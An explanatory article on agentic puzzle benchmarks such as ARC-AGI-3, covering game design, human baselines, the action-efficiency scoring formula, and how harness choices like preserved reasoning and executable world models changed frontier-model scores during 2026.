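# Agentic puzzle benchmarks and frontier-model scores below ten percent

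## What an agentic puzzle benchmark is

An agentic puzzle benchmark is a set of puzzles that an AI system must solve by acting, usually without being told the rules or the goal. The best known is ARC-AGI-3. When it opened in March 2026, all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time) scored below 1%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% under one of the organisers' two test setups.

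Parts of some newer benchmarks are still unsolved. DiG-bench is a collection of 70 text games. In its first results, from August 2026, six of the eight models won none of the 20 hardest games (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Schema*). The best model won 40% of them. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to find. In the best run that Zeng and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra played for 36 hours and left 67 gems uncollected. Witness has twenty levels of unfamiliar rules, BuilderBench requires long exploration, and LongPuzzleBench uses boards that one early move can make unsolvable. Other tests use mazes with switches and gates. EnigmaEval draws on puzzle hunts, where solvers have to work out for themselves how to get from the clues to an answer.

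### Static and agentic puzzles

A sudoku is a static puzzle. The printed grid contains all the information the solver gets, the solver gives one answer, and notes in the margin don't change the puzzle. Most AI benchmarks have worked this way. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, described them as "stateless" in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, meaning that the model receives a question and gives a single answer.

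In an agentic puzzle, the solver sees a situation and a list of possible actions. It has to try the actions to learn what they do and, often, what counts as winning. Each try also changes the situation, for better or worse.

An invented example is a game on a grid two cells high and five wide. A blue square is at the left end of the top row. The fourth cell of that row is grey and the fifth is yellow. The bottom row is black except for its second cell, which is red. The player can move up, down, left or right, and has no instructions.

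| Move | Action | What happens | What the player can now believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | The blue square moves to the second cell | The arrows move the blue square |
| 2 | Right | It moves to the third cell | Nothing new |
| 3 | Right | Nothing changes | Grey blocks the way |
| 4 | Left | It returns to the second cell | Nothing new |
| 5 | Down | It lands on red, and the grey cell vanishes | Red may be a button that removes grey |
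| 6 | Up | It returns to the top row, and grey stays gone | The button works without being held down |
| 7–9 | Right, three times | It passes the spot where grey was and reaches yellow; the level ends | Reaching yellow was the goal |

The player took nine actions to reach the goal. Someone who knew the rules would have needed six. The player used the other three to learn that grey blocks the way, and could not be certain what the goal was until reaching it.

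If one rule were changed so that a second press of the red button sealed the grey cell for good, a careful player could lose the level through a sensible experiment, stepping back onto red to see whether it works as a toggle. The blue square could still move, and the game might not show that yellow is out of reach. A state from which the puzzle can no longer be solved is called a dead end.

The same button could also appear in a static puzzle. The solver would see three pairs of pictures showing the grid before and after a press, then a fourth "before" picture, and would have to produce its "after". The rule is the same and perhaps as hard to infer, but the solver never has to think of stepping on the red cell and isn't penalized for wrong guesses along the way.

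Zeng and colleagues formalize both tasks. When the examples are fixed, the solver receives pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and looks for a program $P$ such that $P(x_i) = y_i$ for every pair. In an unknown environment, the agent at step $t$ receives an observation $o_t$ of the current state $s_t$, which may be only partly visible, and chooses an action $a_t$. The state then becomes $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. The agent knows neither the transition function $T$ nor the completion test $G$, where $G(s) = 1$ means that the puzzle is solved. In the button game, $T$ includes the rule that red removes grey, and $G(s) = 1$ when the blue square is on yellow. The agent's only data come from its own actions and what it observes before and after them, so if it never tries the red cell, it cannot work out what red does, however much it reasons.

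The unknown parts of $T$ and $G$ are the hidden rules, which are game mechanics or goals that the player isn't told. Finding them accounts for more of the difficulty on some benchmarks than on others, and on DiG-bench it seems to account for nearly all of it. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without the rules and 69 with them.

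### Terms that a score depends on

An agent is a model that acts in steps and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A language model needs software, called a harness, to send it each new view of the board, carry out the action it picks, and control what it can remember or run between actions. The harness can matter about as much as the model. In July 2026, the official leaderboard for one ARC-AGI-3 game showed no frontier model getting past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of that game under a different harness. That harness kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

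The foundation now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness adds the provider's own methods for preserving hidden reasoning, including compaction. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is a Provider Adapter score. According to Faisal, the same model scored 70.3% under the Standard harness.

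A game is a set of levels that share rules. A second level of the button game might have two grey cells and two red ones, and a player who understood the first level would start with an advantage. A run is one attempt at a game by one model. Most of the DiG-bench results come from a single run for each model and game, and Battleday and colleagues report no variability between runs, so small differences between models on that benchmark may be due to chance.

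Benchmarks also count different things. DiG-bench counts games won, and an agent wins a game only by clearing every level before its lives run out. MazeBench counts gems. ARC-AGI-3 combines the number of levels completed with the number of actions the agent used compared with people. An agent that cleared only the first nine of ten levels would get no credit for that game on DiG-bench, but it would get most of the credit on ARC-AGI-3 if it had moved efficiently. A score of 8% can therefore mean a few complete wins on DiG-bench or a lot of slow partial progress on ARC-AGI-3.

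Designers usually split their games into a public set that anyone can play and a private set that is withheld. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two private sets of 55 games each: a semi-private set that the organisers use to test outside models, and a fully private set for the competition. DiG-bench has 21 public games and 49 private ones. Public scores are easy to inflate. To show this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 of its public games by replaying human moves, as its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. ARC-AGI-3's public games are also easier than its private ones by design, so a percentage on one set doesn't carry over to the other.

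The human reference is the human result with which a benchmark compares its models, and it differs a great deal from one benchmark to the next:

- For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could qualify only if at least two of them finished it on first sight.
- For DiG-bench, at least one person beat each game at the first attempt. Some of the players came from puzzle-solving communities, and Battleday and colleagues used the results only to confirm that people can beat the games.
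- For MazeBench, Zeng and colleagues used the median of the 50 best players on the public leaderboard. That median is 29 gems out of 100, and those players had put in 37 hours each on average.

A line at "100% human" on a DiG-bench chart means that each game has been beaten by at least one person. It doesn't show how a typical person scores, which nobody has measured. On MazeBench, by contrast, an agent can pass the human reference while still missing most of the gems.

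### From ARC-AGI-1 to interactive games

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, together with a paper in which he argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted a test that would resist memorisation, since AI had already beaten people at games like Go with methods that didn't carry over to other tasks. Every task has its own rule, so stored answers are useless, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning. People solve a task in about 30 seconds. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20% on the private test set by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best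 competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights while it works on the test tasks. Making language models larger had helped little, according to the foundation's report. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which arrived in late 2024 and reason at length before they answer, helped more.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. Some have to be applied in sequence or in combination, and others depend on reading a shape as a symbol. The benchmark was meant to be difficult for systems that could manage only a step or two of reasoning. Tasks take people about five minutes. The average person scored 66%, Kamradt told Scientific American, although the pooled answers of five to ten people included a correct answer to every task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private set, at a computing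 cost of 20 cents a task. A year later the winning entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private set, and Faisal reports that three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. ARC-AGI-2 is now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

The systems behind these scores are often agents themselves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model compressed to run on four graphics cards without internet access. Several agents each write and test small programs that transform the grids, and another process then inspects and revises their answers. Nothing the agents do changes the puzzle's examples, so ARC-AGI-2 remains a static puzzle even when agents solve it.

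The designers dropped the format partly because keeping the test tasks secret no longer gave enough protection. A developer can have a model invent new grid tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning and repeat the process, for up to millions of tasks. If the secret tasks resemble the public ones, the model will have practised something close to each of them before the test. In its report, the foundation says it believes this happened to both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps by accident. Its evidence is a passage in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, which matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta. Those are ARC-AGI's colour codes, and the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The passage is strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that raised the model's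 scores.

The other reason was that a static format leaves out some abilities, which Kamradt listed as planning, exploration, and working out what an environment is like and what the goal might be. Battleday and colleagues criticize tests built on fixed examples more narrowly, saying that they isolate the inference of a rule cleanly but can't measure how well an agent chooses what to try next. The ARC-AGI-3 report says the new games should test four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. Only modelling, the ability to turn observations into predictions, comes from the earlier versions.

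The second reason seems to me-free observers the sturdier of the two, because interaction by itself does nothing about practice.

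## ARC-AGI-3: how the games are built and scored

A developer can have a model invent practice games and train on them, as with grid puzzles. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to guard against this by making each game unlike the others, and the private games unlike the public ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation set up its own studio, where people designed every game by hand. To check that two games were different enough, the team asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put end to end. If so, the games were probably too similar. The 110 private games share few mechanics with the 25 public ones, so practising on imitations of the public games should help less than it did with the older benchmarks.

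### What every game has in common

A game takes place on a grid of 64×64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. After each action the player sees the new grid, or a short series of grids if something slides across the screen. Nothing changes between actions, so there is no penalty for thinking longer. A game has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Many games offer fewer. A click counts as one action, but the player can choose any of the 4,096 cells.

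Players know only which actions are available and that they should try to win.

The designers assumed only that players have "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for concepts that people have without being taught. Here it covers the idea that objects persist and collide, simple geometry such as symmetry and containment, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of familiar things such as keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". The titles are four-character codes because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

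Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers considered it a mistake to build a game around one mechanic and ever larger boards. They aimed for games that a person could finish in about 20 minutes.

The designers also wanted to rule out winning by luck. Their software played the games at random for up to a million steps, and they set the threshold for accepting a level at no more than one random win in 10,000 tries. The tutorial level of the public game ls20 is above that threshold, with a chance of exactly 1 in 355. The designers accepted some lucky wins on tutorials, which carry little weight in the score.

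### The opening of ls20

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, describes a program that lists what is on the screen before the first move. For ls20 the list includes:

- a blue and orange square on a floor of tiles, each five cells wide
- a small blue shape inside a black box, which the floor reaches only from below, in five steps
- a white and grey plus sign, six steps away
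- a second blue shape, twice as large, which would match the one in the box after a quarter turn clockwise
- a yellow bar and three identical red squares

The program can measure all of this, but it has to guess what the objects are for. It assigned an 80% probability to the blue and orange square being the player and 67% to the plus sign being something that changes other objects. Both guesses are right, but on 23 other games, Banwait found that guesses of this kind from the first frame were correct only between 6% and 50% of the time.

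In one game, pressing an arrow key moves a blue and orange square by one tile and shortens a yellow bar, which shows that the player controls the square and has a limited number of moves. The red squares are lives. The player carries a kind of key, shown as the larger blue shape, and stepping on the plus sign rotates it. The level ends only when the player reaches the black box with a key that matches the shape inside, so going straight to the box doesn't work.

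On the second level, the player can refill the yellow bar at stations that work only once. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that assumed the stations were reusable, walked back to an empty one and ran out of energy. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, report that the key's colour also matters on the third level. By the fifth, the marker that turns the key is moving, so the player has to meet it at the right moment. In the preview version that Rudakov and colleagues studied, the last level also hid part of the board.

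Other public games look different. In vc33, switches move white tiles between buckets, and the player uses the changing levels to line up a block with a mark of the same colour on the wall (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*). In r11l, the player clicks to move two handles. A disc stays halfway between them, and the player has to steer it into a ring.

The designers wanted reasoning, not perception, to be the hard part. That fairly describes the games as people experience them, but a program that starts from the raw grid must also identify what is on the screen. When Sawtell-Rickson wrote partial solvers for two of the preview games, 80% of the code was for this task.

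### How people set the standard

The foundation tested its games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, with 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published six days earlier, gives it as 458. Participants attended 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Nobody told them the tests had anything to do with AI. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the level they were on. After 20 minutes on a game, staff asked them to wrap up, and after 30 they had to stop.

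If fewer than two people finished a game, it went back to its designer, who could watch the replays to see where players got stuck.

The launch announcement, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The first figure is easy to misread. It means that people have beaten all of the games, and says little about how often they do so. The foundation's figures for the public games show large differences:

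| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 |

People finished 42% of the public games they tried. The share is probably lower on the private games, which are harder by design. With more time or a larger bonus, people might well have finished more, because many gave up early. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, and since each finished game paid $5, it made sense to leave a hard one and try another. The foundation excluded the sessions in which people did this most blatantly.

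The human baseline for each level is an action count taken from the same sessions. The foundation ranks everyone who completed the level by how many actions they took and uses the median, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it. If four or five people completed a level, the third-lowest count is the baseline. Only two people finished bp35, so the higher of their counts is the baseline for its last level.

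A level's baseline excludes people who failed it, so the "median human" on a late level is the median of those who got that far, who are probably better at the game than the average participant. For the public set, Zeng and colleagues give a total baseline of 17,135 actions over 183 levels, or about 94 per level. Baselines for whole games range from 171 actions for cd82 to 1,843 for wa30. The baseline for the seven levels of ls20 is 776 actions.

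### Why actions count

In the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, entrants were ranked by the number of levels they completed, and the number of actions only broke ties, which rewarded persistence. Rudakov and colleagues built a program that maps every state it visits and heads for the nearest one with untried actions. It doesn't learn and contains no language model. With up to 96,000 actions a game, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games. When they limited each method to 4,000 actions a game, random play solved six levels across the three private games, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved five.

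ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people took. The foundation wanted the score to reflect how quickly people learn, since a person doesn't need thousands of tries to learn what a plus sign does in a game. Thinking and tool calls don't count as actions because neither changes the game. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game the agent needed, regardless of how much computing it did between moves.

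### The formula

The foundation calls its score relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. Each completed level first gets a score of its own:

$$r_l = \frac{h_l}{a_l}, \qquad S_l = \min\left(r_l^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

Here $l$ is the level number, $h_l$ is its human baseline, $a_l$ is the number of actions the agent took, and $r_l$ is the ratio of the two. An agent that matches the baseline scores 1, one that takes twice as many actions scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. The maximum score is 1.15, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0.

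The level scores then combine into a score for the game:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \cdot S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Each game's score is a weighted average across its levels. Levels are weighted by their number, so level 6 counts six times as much as the tutorial. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed, so finishing other levels quickly can't make up for an unfinished one. The overall result is the plain average of the game scores.

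The technical report's version of the first equation puts the cap inside the square, which would let a level score reach 1.32. This looks like a slip, since the report's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum for a level. Zeng and colleagues and Banwait also apply the cap after squaring. The report's formula is also written for five levels, although every game has at least six.

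With six levels, the weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. Some possible results are:

| What the agent does | Calculation | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Solves two levels with twice the human number of actions | (1 + 2) × 0.25 / 21 | 3.6% |
| Solves one level at the human pace | 1 / 21 | 4.8% |
| Solves two levels at the human pace | (1 + 2) / 21 | 14.3% |
| Solves all six with twice the human number of actions | 21 × 0.25 / 21 | 25% |
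| Solves five levels at the human pace | 15 / 21 | 71.4% |
| Solves all six at the human pace | 21 / 21 | 100% |

Very different performances can therefore produce the same low score. If every game has six levels, an agent can score just under 5% either by solving every level with 4.6 times as many actions as people take, or by solving only the tutorial of each game as efficiently as people do.

To save money, the foundation stops an agent on its official leaderboard once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Any level the agent completes is therefore worth at least 1/25 of its full value, and an agent that completed every level would score at least 4%. An official score below 4% means the agent left at least one level unsolved.

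### Is the human score really 100%?

In *momom2's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer momom2 objects that the foundation chose its measures to guarantee a high human score, and calls this "basically p-hacking". The baseline comes only from people who succeeded, and an agent that matches it gets 100% by definition. The writer adds that the foundation didn't calculate the average human score.

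The foundation states the rule openly, so "p-hacking" is the wrong word for it, but the rest of the point holds. In the published replays of ls20, six of the 13 players finished all seven levels, two stopped after the fifth, and the other five completed two at most. Even if they had all played with perfect efficiency on the levels they completed, the limit on scores for unfinished games would have kept their average to 56%. A model that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 has done much better than a typical participant.

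This explains little of the result at launch. Someone who solved only the tutorial of each six-level game, at the baseline pace, would score 4.8%, and no model came close to that.

### How the rules changed after launch

The scoring formula changed twenty days after the benchmark opened. Until then, the baseline was the second-best player rather than the median, and a level score couldn't go above 1, as The Decoder reported at the time in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The squaring and the level weights are older than the launch by about two weeks. ARC Prize (2026) dates them to 9 March in the release notes for its software toolkit.

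On 14 April, the foundation switched the baseline to the median because one or two lucky players could previously set a baseline that skill alone wouldn't reach. On at least one level, an early choice that players had no way of judging could rule out the shortest solution. The foundation also raised the cap to 1.15 because, under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%.

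Suppose an agent plays the first five levels of a six-level game a little faster than the human baseline and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the sixth. It would score (15 + 1.5) / 21, or 78.6%, under the old cap and can reach (17.25 + 1.5) / 21, or 89.3%, under the new one.

The limit based on completed levels was added on the same day. It would have made no difference before, when level scores couldn't exceed 1, because their average couldn't exceed the share of levels completed. With level scores capped at 1.15, the average can exceed that share.

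ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is small compared with the scores of later 2026 models, but as large as the best score at launch. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) also lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on that date, so public scores from March and May aren't based on exactly the same games.

### The scores at launch

The first results came from the official setup, in which every model received the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation has published two sets of figures for the same four models:

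| Model | At launch, 25 March 2026 | Technical report, 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| xAI's Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The April figures are for the semi-private games. The new rules can't account for all of the differences, because GPT-5.4's score fell, and rescoring an old run could raise its result but not lower it. For the same group of players, the median never takes fewer actions than the second-best, and a higher cap can't reduce a score. The foundation may have run the models again or changed their settings.

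Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first between the two columns, so the order probably means little. All four models had solved almost nothing. If every game had six levels, an agent could score 0.48% by solving the tutorial at the human pace in one game out of ten and nothing else.

### What went wrong in the replays

Every run leaves a record of the model's moves, often with its reasoning. On 1 May 2026 the foundation published a study of 160 such records of two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, playing the public games. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%.

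For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game. They had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with these strategies, then checked the findings by hand. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.5 because it didn't reveal its reasoning in the standard test. The foundation ran it again in a mode that asked it to explain itself, which may have changed how it played. The study names three kinds of failure and calls the first the most common, but it doesn't count how often each occurred.

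In cd82 and cn04, Opus 4.7 saw what its actions did but didn't find the rule of the game. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never connected the two, and scored 0%. In cn04, where the pieces have connectors that must meet, Opus learned that it could rotate a piece and then place it. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, and mistook changes in the top row of the screen for progress.

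**Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. A Breakout player has no reason to step on a plus sign or compare two blue shapes, and GPT-5.5 scored 0% on the game. Elsewhere, models mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. The designers had tried to avoid resemblance to existing games, so knowledge of those games was more likely to mislead players than help them. A resemblance can be a sensible first guess, but the models were wrong to keep using moves on it.

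Opus 4.7 solved the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions. Its play relied on the false premise that a click teleported the character it controlled, but the level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required it to match shapes and push them. Opus relied on the same premise when it planned to click on each target to fill it, and it got no further.

Opus scored 2.04% on ka59. The game has seven levels, so the weights add up to 28 and the first level is worth at most 3.6% without a bonus for speed. The score implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for that level. Opus was nearly as efficient as a person on a level it had misunderstood, so even a good score on a level is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules.

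Understanding the first level wasn't always enough to finish a game either. In ar25, the player moves shapes whose mirror images move with them. Opus worked this out within four moves and cleared the first level, though its score of 0.15% implies it took more than four times as many actions as the baseline. On the second level, it took 227 moves to discover that the mirror line itself could move. It then got sidetracked by theories about punching holes and never finished.

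The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and kept it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but had trouble acting on it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect, then went back to wondering whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it identified the two targets and saw that it could switch to a second character, but never committed to a plan that used them.

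## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months

In ar25, GPT-5.5 named the right rule and then went back to guessing at other games. It may have forgotten the rule. OpenAI pointed out in July 2026 that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model kept an insight only if it had written it in its notes.

Scores had begun to rise by then. The table gives RHAE scores on the 55 semi-private games.

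| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1 June | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
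| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The dates from July on and each model's best score come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal gives the Standard scores of the last three models. ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it is presumably the adapter, since the model's Standard score is 81.2%.

Some of the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% in the first row may be due to a change in the prompt. When the foundation tested Opus 4.8, it rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry notes from one move to the next. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

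The most widely shared comparison in September set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these scores come from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, scores still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply or act. That reasoning stays in the conversation during training, in ChatGPT, and in Codex, the company's coding tool. The official harness kept only a list of past moves with brief notes, so Sol lost the plan behind its moves and had to interpret the game again on every turn.

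The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. The human baseline for a public level averages about 94 actions. An agent that took that many actions would no longer be able to see its first moves before it was halfway through the level.

OpenAI retained the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which kept a summary of the early moves. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens (the word-pieces a model writes). OpenAI found that Sol spent less time reasoning before each move when it had access to its earlier reasoning. The company reported only the combined effect of the two changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

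OpenAI also used the published replays to estimate the average human tester's score on the public games, and got 48%. momom2 had complained that this number was missing. By that estimate, Sol with both settings still scored below the average tester, though it was much closer than its official score suggested.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Opus 5 had just scored on the semi-private games, which are harder. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model was ahead.

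### The case for one harness, and the case against

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models through the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information a player needs to solve each game, and the model has to decide what to write down. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

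OpenAI objects that a test result always depends on the settings and the prompt as well as the model, and that a generic harness can remove something that one company's models rely on and another's don't. It recommends testing models with the settings people use in practice.

François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, conceded much of this. In his response to OpenAI's results, which The Decoder reported, he said that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed. He considered general settings fair if a provider offered them to all its customers and hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that this created "a potential parity issue" between providers, but found it acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. In September the foundation began publishing both kinds of score.

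Astra's results make it possible to check both arguments. The foundation ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: approximate cost | Adapter: approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
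| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort. As Constantin notes, that is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This strongly supports OpenAI's position. Astra could learn nearly all of these games, but a reader who saw only the Standard scores would have concluded that it couldn't. When Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs also took only about 27% of the time and half the tokens.

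The bottom two rows are odd because, in the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but OpenAI's account of Sol suggests a reason. With private reasoning switched off, a model may do more of its reasoning in visible text, which it can carry forward, while at low effort it reasons in private and loses the result. If so, the adapter would have no hidden reasoning to preserve in the bottom row, and most of its advantage there would have to come from how it keeps and compacts the rest of the conversation.

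The scores also support ARC Prize. The adapter no longer separates the best models, which all score between 97% and 100% with it, but the Standard harness does, and it ranks them differently. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness but loses by two with the adapter. From the adapter to the Standard harness, Fable 5.2's score drops by about 17 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30, and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48.

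The same harness therefore suits some models better than others. These differences could reflect how well a model chooses what to write down, which seems worth measuring, or how far each company trains its models to depend on hidden reasoning, which has little to do with learning a game. OpenAI seems right that a low Standard score is poor evidence that a model can't work out unfamiliar rules. The foundation still has good reason to publish the score, because it measures how well a model performs when it must manage its own memory.

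### Schema: writing the rules down as a program

The Schema harness goes much further than the adapter. Zeng and colleagues wanted to replace written notes, which get vaguer each time a model summarises them, with an executable world model, a program the agent writes to predict what each action will do. The language model still decides what to investigate, and the harness gives it tools for four tasks.

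**Write a program of the rules.** The agent writes a program $P$ that takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)$$

Here $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted screen, and $z_t$ is a memory that the program keeps for things the screen doesn't show.

The harness replays every action the agent has taken in the game and compares the program's predictions with what happened. The program passes only if every prediction matches. If it fails, the agent gets the mismatches, with the predicted and actual results side by side, and revises the program. Each revision has to pass the whole history again, so the agent can't fix one rule and break another without noticing.

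With a program that predicts the game, the agent can also search for moves without using up actions in the real game. The agent names a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a spot where it can test something, and the harness tries sequences of actions in the program until one gets there. The agent can choose a standard search method or write its own.

The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. As long as they match, it continues without calling the language model. At the first mismatch, it drops the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the agent.

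Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with the third level of ls20, the game with the rotating key. The agent's program covers rotation but not colour, so it predicts that the key will stay orange. The program had been consistent with everything the agent had seen, so checking old moves would not have exposed the gap. When the key turns blue, the harness stops, and the agent has the observation it needs to add the missing rule.

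The researchers tested Schema on the 25 public games with four model configurations. In the basic official harness, these scored between 1.2% and 20.2% and won between none and six games. With Schema they scored between 86.1% and 99.2% and won between 22 and 25. The researchers also tried each model in its maker's own coding harness (Claude Code for the Claude models, Codex for Sol), where it could keep notes and run code:

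| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

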